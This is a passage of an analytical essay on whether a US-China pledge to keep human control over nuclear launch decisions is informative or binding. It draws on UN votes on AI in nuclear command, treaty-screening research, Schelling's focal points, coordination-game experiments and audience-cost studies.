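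China's earlier refusals were therefore weak evidence that it meant to automate, and its later agreement was weak evidence that it did not. The long resistance before the agreement does not by itself make the agreement informative. Suppose reliable states in China's position would sign 40 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 30 per cent. Both would often refuse, and a signature would raise the observer's confidence that the state is reliable only from 80 to 84 per cent.

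### Russia's veto on nuclear weapons in orbit

Russia's position is less clear. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control without mentioning AI. But Russia had not made the explicit declaration that Dean requested in May 2024, and it has the partly automated Perimeter system. Just over a week before Dean's appeal, it had refused to restate a rule that already legally bound it.

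In February 2024, US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. On 24 April, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to affirm that states must obey the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia vetoed the draft resolution, China abstained, and the other 13 members voted for it. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then asked why a state that was following the rules would not reaffirm them, and what Russia might be hiding.

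Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the treaty already contained the ban and that the draft was a cynical ploy. He also objected that the draft singled out weapons of mass destruction when the Council should ban all weapons from space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to that effect, but it won only seven of the nine votes it needed.

The draft also went beyond the treaty, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit but not to develop them. It called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. If the American intelligence was right, that clause was aimed at a programme Russia was running, and Russia would be expected to veto it to protect the programme. A government with no such programme might still have resented the accusation, but it could have abstained, as China did. The veto is therefore better evidence of bad intentions than China's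 absence from the Seoul list, though it would be much weaker evidence without the separate intelligence.

Thomas-Greenfield's question could also be put to her own government. Each year Russia and its partners ask the General Assembly to endorse a promise not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. In December 2025 the resolution passed by 123 votes to 52, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and its allies vote against it because they consider the promise unverifiable and the sponsors insincere. Few observers take those votes as evidence that a country such as Luxembourg plans to arm satellites.

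### The General Assembly vote on human control

The nuclear-armed states had to take a position on human control itself in 2025, when Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and transmit orders. Mexico had consulted other governments since July and softened its draft to attract support. Egypt voted for the softened text but regretted how much less ambitious it had become, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

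In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies that affirm and implement this principle, and to rule out systems that initiate nuclear decisions autonomously. It also asked them to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry out those policies. The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The Assembly also put the subject on its 2026 agenda.

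Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, as did the six states listed below.

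| State | Vote | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The text is premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation in the committee |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the American, British and French reason |
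| India | Abstained | The subject needs more study, and AI might improve command systems |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside command systems and ignores differences in how states run and disclose theirs |

The reasons for China and Pakistan come from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), and the other governments' reasons come from their own statements.

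These votes help show how often states that declare a policy of human control still refuse to endorse it. The United States, Britain and France had the most explicit policies of any nuclear powers, and all three voted no. Their joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement. India abstained, though it told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. An observer who treated refusal as a sign of plans to automate would have had to suspect every nuclear power.

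The objection about AI's benefits had some substance. The preamble mentions useful applications in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but not in running command systems. Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint even though they voted for the resolution, and Japan cited the balance between risks and opportunities as its reason for abstaining.

Russia argued instead that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in conflicting ways, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland partly agreed, saying that the text did not address what ensuring human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. If Russia is right, the same criticism applies to the declarations that the United States, Britain, France and China have already made.

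### Why states reject their own policy in someone else's words

Some states refuse because the text goes beyond what they have already promised. The resolution covers entire command systems, not just the decision to use nuclear weapons, and calls for published policies and reports. A government can believe in human control and still not want other countries to ask how it works. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers voted as they did because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about their conduct.

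Who writes the text also matters. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject first, which would have let them control the drafting. In 2023 China abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons, although it says it supports a ban on them. Tong Zhao told Breaking Defense that China seemed reluctant to give the Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI and preferred an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Similarly, nothing could go into the common sentence at Lima without Xi's approval.

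American behaviour changed in the same direction after Trump took office. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broad resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The US delegation said that the text might lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The refusal reflected the new government's view of international regulation. American nuclear policy had not changed, so a rival would have been wrong to read the refusal as a sign of a change in how launch decisions are made.

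In February 2026 the conference series that produced the Seoul blueprint met in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration on military AI, and this time neither China nor the United States was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, told the conference that weapons systems should always remain under human control.

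Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, attributed China's refusal to vague language about responsible use and to fears that the rules would preserve Western technological advantages. Jin thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and avoid writing rules with countries like China. A Chinese official newspaper is a poor guide to American motives, but its account of China's own reluctance resembles what Zhao had said more than two years earlier. Jin also suggested that both governments were motivated by their inability to verify each other's compliance.

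A government trying to judge a rival would learn most from the rival's refusal to endorse a text that it had helped to draft, that added nothing to its declared policy and that required no disclosure. None of the refusals described here meets all three conditions. The Lima statement came close, so a Chinese refusal there would have been more worrying than the one in Seoul.

### Whether agreements change states or sort them

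States' compliance after signing is also easy to misread. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, responds to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their agreements and concluded that enforcement matters little. It argues that states may comply so often because most agreements require little of them. The paper defines an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Two countries that would each charge a 20 per cent tariff without an agreement gain little by breaking a promise to charge 19. If they had promised to charge nothing, cheating would be far more tempting, and the agreement would need penalties to survive.

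By this definition, a pledge to continue an existing policy has no depth when it is made. The Lima statement would gain depth only if one of the two governments later wanted automation.

Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein debated whether signing an agreement has an effect of its own, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty as their case. Members that accept Article VIII may not restrict payments for ordinary trade or run several exchange rates at once without the IMF's approval. Members that do not accept it can keep existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement, and many did so for decades. The case is unusually well documented because the IMF records each country's restrictions every year. Researchers can therefore compare a country's conduct before and after acceptance, and compare countries that accepted with those that did not.

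In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for economic conditions. Governments were also more likely to accept and obey the rule when other countries in their region did. Simmons argued that the treaty constrains the states that join it because accepting the article promises investors that a government will keep its currency usable, and breaking that promise would damage its reputation with them.

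Von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the treaty might mostly attract countries that would have complied anyway. Since 1960 the IMF had advised members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, and to make sure they were unlikely to need them again. A government that accepted was therefore often restating its existing policy, promising to continue what it had just begun to do. Its private determination to keep its economy open could explain both why it signed and why it complied, and no data set records that determination. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates signing and complying together and allows unobserved causes to affect both. In that model, the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

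Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both sort states and constrain them, and that von Stein's result depended on strong statistical assumptions. They compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured characteristics and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's main concern. Both sides accept that some sorting takes place, but their exchange did not settle the size of the constraining effect.

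Sorting is discouraging for anyone who hopes a pledge will change behaviour, but it makes the pledge informative to observers. If governments that intend to keep an open economy accept Article VIII more often than others do, a government's acceptance gives investors evidence of its intentions, even if it changes no policy. A pledge on human control would be informative in the same way if unreliable states avoided it.

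Such sorting was likely under Article VIII because the IMF could see whether a country had reimposed restrictions, and so could the banks and traders whose payments the restrictions blocked. A government that expected to need restrictions soon therefore had good reason to wait before accepting the article. With the Lima statement, a government unsure of its commitment to human control over nuclear decisions had much less reason to stay away, because outsiders could not see how it made those decisions.

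## Shared wording as a point of coordination

A pledge can be useful even if it reveals nothing about either government's intentions. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely without knowing each other's character, as long as each expects the other to keep to the same side. Defenders of the Lima statement can argue that it worked this way. Each government already had its own rule or practice, and the statement gave them one sentence that each could expect the other to follow.

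The idea comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Suppose two parachutists land apart and must find each other. If one of them had idly remarked during the flight that he would head for the highest hill, both will go there, even if the other hates climbing. The hill is a focal point, an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. A focal point has to stand out, but it need not be fair or convenient.

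Schelling argued that focal points also matter when people can talk. In most negotiations each side would rather concede a little more than lose the agreement, and each knows this about the other. They therefore need a stopping place from which neither expects the other to retreat. An army that falls back to a river can convince its enemy that it will stand there, but if it retreats past the river, no later position looks final. A negotiator who drops a demand from 60 to 50 per cent can hold firm, while one who drops to 49 seems likely to keep conceding.

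Schelling concluded that unspoken limits in war, and in restrained competition generally, must differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in Europe. They could have tried to confine gas to military targets or to defending forces, but allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and when, which using none avoided. In Korea, the line between atomic and other weapons was similarly clear, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to maintain.

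Most European powers had also signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes a later passage in which Schelling denies that the protocol itself explains the restraint. He argues that the protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they wanted to, and the threat of retaliation gave them a reason to. On this view, a pledge can define a limit, but states need a separate incentive to respect it.

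### Public statements without penalties

The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied the same reasoning to domestic law in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). People usually explain obedience by punishment or respect for authority, and McAdams adds that a law can also change conduct by changing what people expect of each other. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives his example of a one-way traffic sign, which might work without police or any respect for the legislature. A driver who expects everyone else to follow the sign would be foolish to drive the other way.

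McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested this with a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. A message from outside the game highlighted one of the two stable outcomes, and players tended to settle on that outcome even when a visibly random device had picked the message. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes a similar experiment in which players received a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. They coordinated 40 per cent of the time without a suggestion and 98 per cent of the time when it pointed to an efficient and even-handed outcome, but "unfair" suggestions succeeded only 16 per cent of the time.

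Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. McAdams and Nadler concede in a later paper, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, that the theory is exceedingly difficult to test in the field. Posner objects in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that game-theoretic accounts of social norms seemed able to explain too much. Game theory can more easily show that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour than that rational people will cooperate.

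Schelling's parachutist example raises a more specific doubt about whether a joint statement was needed at Lima. One parachutist's remark about the hill could coordinate both without the other's agreement, so the American declaration of 2022 might have been enough. But China's later refusals to endorse similar language left its expectations unclear. After Lima, each government knew that the other had accepted the sentence, and knew that the other knew this.

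### When a change in expectations is enough

In Aumann's game, with its payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a pledge changes a government's choice only if it raises the government's confidence in its rival from below seven-eighths (87.5 per cent) to above it. A rise from 80 to 89 per cent does so. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent is larger but doesn't change the choice. Neither does a rise from 90 to 99 per cent, because the government would have kept human control anyway. If the Lima statement raised confidence only from 80 to 82 per cent, as seems plausible if it worked by revealing intentions, it didn't change the choice either.

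A focal point can also raise confidence by easing each government's worry that the other doubts it. Suppose Washington sees a 5 per cent chance that Beijing will delegate launch decisions to machines whatever happens. In the other 95 per cent of cases, Beijing prefers to keep human control as long as it expects Washington to do so. Washington worries that Beijing may lose that confidence, and puts the chance that Beijing keeps human control in those cases at 84 per cent. Washington's overall confidence is then 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80 per cent, which is too low for it to keep humans in control, so it delegates. If a shared statement raises the 84 per cent to 95 per cent, overall confidence rises to about 90 per cent and Washington keeps humans in control, even though it still sees a 5 per cent chance that Beijing will delegate regardless.

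This effect is limited. If there is a 15 per cent chance that Beijing will delegate regardless, even perfect mutual reassurance leaves Washington only 85 per cent confident that Beijing won't, which is too low.

How sure a government must be of its rival depends on the payoffs. Suppose a government gets 5 instead of 0 when it is the only one to keep human control, perhaps because its submarines could survive any attack. It then needs to be only two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same, so if it is 80 per cent sure, it keeps human control without any pledge. Shared wording therefore matters most when being the only one to show restraint is dangerous and the two governments already almost trust each other.

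Aumann's objection still applies, because a government about to abandon human control out of fear would affirm it too. Whether people gain confidence from such statements anyway is an empirical question.

### What players do in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had players choose between a safe option, which always paid 800 points, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, both players almost never chose the risky option in the later rounds. When one player could announce an intention first, 53 per cent of pairs did, and when both could, 90 per cent did. Crawford calls this role of talk reassurance. But a player who plans to take the safe 800 gains nothing by misleading the other, so Aumann's argument does not fully apply.

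Charness used Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners, and one member of each pair first marked a slip to show which option he or she intended to play. Both players then chose the better option 86 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent in groups without messages. The rates with messages were almost the same in two easier versions, with thresholds of two-thirds and five-sixths. These results contradict Aumann's prediction that the promise would convey no information.

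Honesty alone does not explain why the students kept their word. When Charness gave other students a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did. In another test of the five-sixths version of Aumann's game, senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and pairs reached the better outcome only 38 per cent of the time. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, while cooperation quickly collapsed in two others.

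Clark, Kay and Sefton got results much closer to Aumann's prediction in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997; final version 2001). They recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds with a new partner in each. Half made simultaneous announcements by computer before choosing, and the other half played without messages. Some played the game Cooper and colleagues had used, and others played one with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, which has the same seven-eighths threshold as Aumann's. Players announced the better option about as often in both games. When both players had announced it, 93 per cent of pairs followed through in Cooper and colleagues' safer game but only 25 per cent in the Aumann-type game.

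| Experiment | Who announces | Can a player gain by misleading the other? | Better outcome without messages | Better outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, safer game | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann-type game | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's payoffs | One player | Yes | 17% | 86% |

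Charness repeated the Manchester game with one-way written messages, and 84 per cent of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs alone do not explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. The gap may come from who speaks, whether the message is on paper or what each group of players expected of the others. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found a similar pattern among 136 people online. They reached the better outcome 20 per cent of the time without messages, 90 per cent with one-way messages and 51 per cent with two-way messages. Some two-way failures came from conflicting announcements, a problem that Biden and Xi avoided because their officials could settle the wording beforehand. But conflicting announcements cannot explain the Manchester result, because most players there broke agreements they had just made.

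Talk helped much less when only one player stood to gain from the better outcome. In Agranov's version of that game, messages raised the success rate from 2 per cent to about 28 per cent. The improvement was smaller mainly because players proposed the better option less often. A shared pledge might therefore fail if one government came to believe that human control mostly benefited the other. Talk can also lead people to settle on the worse option. In a third Manchester game, Clark and colleagues gave players every reason to be honest, and about half the announcements were for the less rewarding choice.

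Laboratory players resemble governments only loosely. Those in Barcelona earned about ten dollars each, so they could lose little by trusting the wrong person. They learned the result after every round and could adjust, whereas a government may never learn how its rival's command system works. These experiments also tested individuals, as did those that Agranov surveys in *Communication in Games*, whereas a government is more like a team whose members disagree. On the other hand, governments have reputations and deal with each other for decades, which should help them coordinate. The experiments show that messages can change behaviour even when they are free to send and a liar would send the same ones, but they give no reliable estimate of how much the Lima statement changed anyone's expectations.

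### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

The closest historical parallel is a pledge about a weapon that neither superpower had deployed. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry other loads anywhere on earth. On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. He said such weapons made no military sense for either side, which implies that restraint was best whatever the rival did. But he also said nothing would do more to stimulate a Soviet programme than an American one, which implies that each side's choice depended on the other's.

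On 19 September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree on a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States reaffirmed its own policy of not placing them there. The Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October. It welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The resolution was not legally binding and did not provide for inspections. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, made almost the same wording legally binding.

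The ban on orbiting weapons has the simplicity that Schelling recommended, because a single confirmed weapon is a breach. Neither government could inspect the other's satellites, so a limit of ten weapons would have led to disputes about the count.

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because most of the restraint would probably have happened anyway. A bomb in low orbit passes near a given target only about twice a day, while a ground-based missile can reach it at any time in about half an hour. An orbiting bomb would also be expensive, hard to maintain and less accurate, and a malfunction could drop it on the wrong country. The pledge may have helped by weakening the case for a precautionary programme. Without it, military planners could have cited every unexplained satellite as a reason to start one, but it is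 hard to show that either government would have done so.

The Soviet Union showed how narrow the wording was. On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed that the Soviets appeared to be testing a fractional orbital bombardment system. The missile would send a warhead along a low orbital path and brake it before it completed one circuit of the earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south and avoid the early-warning radars, which faced north. However, the system carried a smaller warhead than an ordinary missile and was less accurate.

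McNamara said the system did not violate the treaty, because the weapon would not complete a full orbit and the tests did not involve nuclear warheads. Some lawyers replied that an object moving at orbital speed is in orbit even if it comes down early. Their reading would have made little practical difference, because Article IV covers only objects that carry weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union could test and deploy the missile without a breach, and would break the rule only by launching it armed, most likely in a nuclear war.

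Soviet work on the system had begun before the 1963 resolution, so its engineers did not design it to fit the text. More likely, Moscow could accept the text because it did not rule out the missile. The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1969 and had retired them by 1983. To close the gap in the wording, the two governments had to name the weapon, and the SALT II treaty they signed in 1979 expressly banned fractional orbital missiles, although it never entered into force. By the time they signed it, American satellites could detect launches in any direction, which had removed much of the system's advantage.

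The main rule held despite the gap. The United States did not respond by putting bombs in orbit, and both governments went on treating permanent stationing as forbidden. Even when Russia vetoed a new affirmation of the ban in 2024, it argued that the treaty already contained the ban. A rule with a clear core can apparently last after an adversary exploits a gap in it, at least when what the rule forbids is not very useful.

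### What "human control" rules out

The Lima sentence also clearly excludes a machine that detects an attack and launches nuclear weapons without any person deciding to. It does not mention AI, so it excludes a simple automatic trigger as much as an advanced model. Like "no gas", the line between a person deciding and no person deciding is a difference in kind. The wording is much less clear about other cases.

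| Arrangement | Does the Lima wording exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A machine detects an attack and launches with no human decision | Yes |
| A leader switches on an automatic system in a crisis, and it later launches by itself | Unclear, since a person made a decision, but before any attack |
| An AI system reports an attack, and a president orders a launch | No |
| Software recommends a strike, and a president has one minute to approve it | Probably not, unless "control" requires time to judge |
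| Officers launch after losing contact with their leaders | No, since the wording does not say which humans must decide |
| A president orders a strike, and the weapon navigates to its target by itself | No |

An automatic system that a leader switches on in advance is the nearest equivalent to a fractional orbit. Its owner could argue that a human made the decision, just as Moscow could argue that its warhead never completed an orbit. A critic could answer that the leader only authorised a machine to decide later. Russia's Perimeter system might pass even a stricter test, because by most accounts officers in a protected bunker would make the final launch decision. Most governments face the harder question of how much AI can shape the advice a commander receives before the commander's approval becomes a formality.

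Experts from both countries have tried to define some of these words. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI. The American participants' glossary, which Brookings (2024) published less than three months before Lima, defines "meaningful human control" in three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful. Finally, designers must have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it.

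By that standard, a president who approved a machine's recommendation within a minute, with no way to check it, would probably not have control. But the glossary is not official and does not specifically define control over nuclear decisions. The Lima sentence also omits the word "meaningful". The Chinese experts wrote their own glossaries too. The glossaries help each side understand what the other means, but they do not commit the two governments to one definition.

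Vagueness probably made the Lima agreement easier to reach. Defining "control" would have raised questions about warning times, software and the chain of command, which neither government wants to answer in public. Leaving out the systems that inform a launch decision makes the agreement's sentence narrow rather than vague, and a narrow rule can still be a good focal point. The problem is the word "control", which can mean anything from a considered judgement to pressing a button on request, so disputes about it become disputes of degree.

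The Lima sentence also competes with the broader American and General Assembly wording. Schelling observed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can make it less obvious by adding more definitions. Russia's complaint that states have no agreed definition of human control is accurate, but it could serve that purpose.

Secrecy is a more serious weakness than vagueness. Soldiers would have known quickly if an enemy had used gas, and the United States could watch Soviet missile tests. But neither the United States nor China can see whether the other has automated a launch decision. Each government can use the shared sentence to predict what its rival will do, but if the prediction is wrong, it probably won't find out before a crisis.

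More precise wording could close the largest gap without inspections. The two governments could affirm that a person must give each launch order after receiving warning of the attack it responds to. This would exclude automatic systems that leaders switch on in advance. The new wording would reveal no more about sensors or communications than the current wording does, but a government that wanted to keep automatic retaliation as an option would find it harder to accept.

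## Whether a public pledge makes reversal costlier

A promise that gives a rival little new information could still deter a government from changing its policy later. Voters or elites at home might punish a leader who broke the promise, and other governments might retaliate or trust the country less.

### Gains, penalties and the chance of exposure

The standard model of audience costs comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Two states in a public crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down pays a penalty at home, and the penalty grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who does not want to fight therefore has reason to give way early, and one who stays in after the penalty has become large is probably willing to fight. The audience need not be voters, because elites in many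 authoritarian states can also weaken or remove a leader. The threats those states make in military disputes seem to work about as well as democracies' threats.

Bearce and Cook (2015) point out that the audience-cost argument assumes citizens can observe when their government defaults on an international commitment. An empty threat in a crisis is easy to expose, but a government may be able to break a pledge of restraint in secret.

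In a simple model, a government breaks a pledge if its gain from doing so, *b*, is greater than the expected penalty, *q* × *a*, where *q* is the chance that others expose the breach and *a* is the penalty if they do. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty 40. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the expected penalty is 4 and the government breaks the pledge. If the chance is 0.5, the expected penalty is 20 and the government keeps it. With these numbers, the government breaks the pledge whenever the chance of exposure is below 10/40, or 0.25.

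A public pledge accounts for only part of the penalty for reversal. A government caught handing its launch decisions to a machine would alarm voters and rivals even if it had never promised anything. If that alarm amounts to a penalty of 30 units and breaking the promise adds 10, the pledge accounts for only 10 of the 40.

| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty without a pledge | Expected penalty with a pledge | What a government that would gain 10 does |
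|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | Automates either way |
| 0.3 | 9 | 12 | Automates without a pledge, keeps human control with one |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Keeps human control either way |

With these numbers, the pledge changes the decision only if the chance of exposure is between a quarter and a third. A heavier penalty for breaking the promise would widen that range, but it could not make up for very good concealment. If the chance of exposure were 0.1, the total penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter anyone.

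The chance of exposure is probably very low for software inside a secret command system. Replacing an officer's judgement with a program would not require a new silo or a missile flight that satellites could detect, and the same computers could run either arrangement. Outsiders would depend on a defector, a leaked document or an intercepted message, and the government could reply that the software only gives advice. So *q* combines the chances that someone discovers the change, that others believe the report, and that they agree it breaks the promise. If each of the three is one half, *q* is one eighth, and a penalty of 40 has an expected value of 5.

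A pledge of this kind probably constrains Washington more than Beijing, because American nuclear programmes face much more scrutiny than Chinese ones. American programmes pass through congressional committees and private contractors, and journalists cover them. An American officer or engineer who knew about the public promise might also be more willing to report a breach.

A pledge restrains a government more when the reversal has to be open, as it would be if the government built an automatic system to deter attack. Exposure would then be certain, so breaking the pledge would add the full 10 to the cost of reversal. That would stop a government that stood to gain between 30 and 40.

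### What the public punishes

Michael Tomz ran the best-known test of whether voters impose audience costs. In his experiment, published in 2007, just over 1,100 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to stop the invasion by force and then done nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Levendusky and Horowitz used a similar design in 2012 and found a gap of about 22 points.

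Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that this happens much outside surveys. Their 2011 article, *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders considered unambiguous threats imprudent and avoided them. The public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. In the few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, the public had wanted a tough policy before the leader made a threat. The finding that leaders avoid unambiguous threats bears directly on Lima, where two governments agreed on a sentence without defining "control". Leaders who expect to be punished for breaking a commitment can word it vaguely enough that it is hard to break.

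Tomz's comparison also combines two reactions, because a president who threatens force and then backs down has both broken a promise and made a threat, which some voters dislike in itself. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated these reactions in a 2016 experiment on Americans and found that the public punishes both. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two reactions varies considerably with a leader's constituency. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* notes that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war, and a leader might accept the first to avoid the second. The paper therefore measures presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war, in two large survey experiments.

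The most useful experiment for judging pledges that restate existing policy concerns tariffs. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) set out to separate dislike of a broken promise from dislike of the new policy. The distinction matters for a pledge like Lima's because people would dislike the new policy even without the pledge.

An earlier version, Chaudoin's 2012 working paper of the same title, describes the design in detail. In May and June 2012, American respondents read about a policymaker deciding whether to impose trade barriers. They saw arguments for and against the barriers, learned what the policymaker had decided, and said whether they approved. The argument against the barriers varied at random, and some respondents read that the barriers were inconsistent with earlier international agreements. Every group judged a decision about the same trade barriers, so the design avoids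 the flaw in Tomz's comparison, where one president had made a threat and the other had not. Respondents also gave their views on trade policy.

Across the whole sample, approval fell significantly when people learned of the broken agreement, consistent with earlier studies. But the effect came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. Presumably the free traders already disliked the barriers, and the protectionists liked them enough to overlook the broken agreement.

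Chaudoin got similar results in a follow-up survey that primed people towards a view on trade instead of asking for theirs. The follow-up work also gave respondents different reasons to oppose a policy that broke a treaty. The prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both moved opinion more than inconsistency did. Chaudoin concludes that what the public wants constrains leaders more than what they have promised. The working paper gives the example of Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. The court later pursued six politicians over violence after the 2007 election. Although Kenya's promise to the court was the same across the country, 82 per cent of people in one western region were happy about the court's action, compared with 44 per cent in the Central region, where some of the accused were popular.

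The result is discouraging for the Lima statement, because the more the public already cares about human control, the less the pledge adds. Most people would presumably object to a machine that could launch nuclear weapons, with or without a promise. Suppose breaking a promise lowers a leader's approval by 2 points among people with a firm view of the policy and by 20 among people with none. If 60 per cent of the public has a firm view, overall approval falls by about 9 points. If 90 per cent does, it falls by about 4.

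A pledge may have more effect on technical questions, such as how far software should filter the warnings that reach a president, because few people have an opinion on them. But people without an opinion are also unlikely to hear about a breach, and an unclear breach is easier to explain away.

Trade may be a poor guide to nuclear weapons, since tariffs affect people's jobs and prices directly. Experiments on other kinds of commitment have found larger effects. In a 2008 working paper that Chaudoin discusses, Tomz gave people arguments about an embargo on Burma, and those who learned that it would violate international law were 17 per cent more likely to oppose it. In 2021 Tomz and Jessica Weeks reported that Americans were much readier to defend a victim of aggression if the United States had an alliance with it. Respondents worried about the country's reputation and felt a moral obligation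 to an ally. The experiment is roughly a security version of Chaudoin's trade experiment, since it varies the promise and keeps the proposed military action the same. But an alliance is usually a binding treaty with a partner who has relied on it. Nobody seems to have tested a political commitment to continue an existing policy, and breaking one should produce a weaker reaction.

The Chinese public can also punish a leader's inconsistency, at least in surveys. In two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. However, respondents approved of vague threats even when the government did not act on them. They were judging whether their government had stood up to foreigners. A pledge of restraint to the United States is different,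 because nationalists might forgive or even applaud a government for breaking it.

Foreign criticism can add to the penalty a government faces at home for breaking a pledge. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), studied the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country sets its own emissions target and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In national surveys in the United States, criticism from foreign countries raised public support for compliance. The effect was larger when the government had partly complied than when it had done nothing, although a partly compliant government could reduce the effect by replying to the criticism. Democrats responded more than Republicans. A non-binding promise can therefore put some pressure on a government, but in this case foreign governments could check compliance against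 emissions figures.

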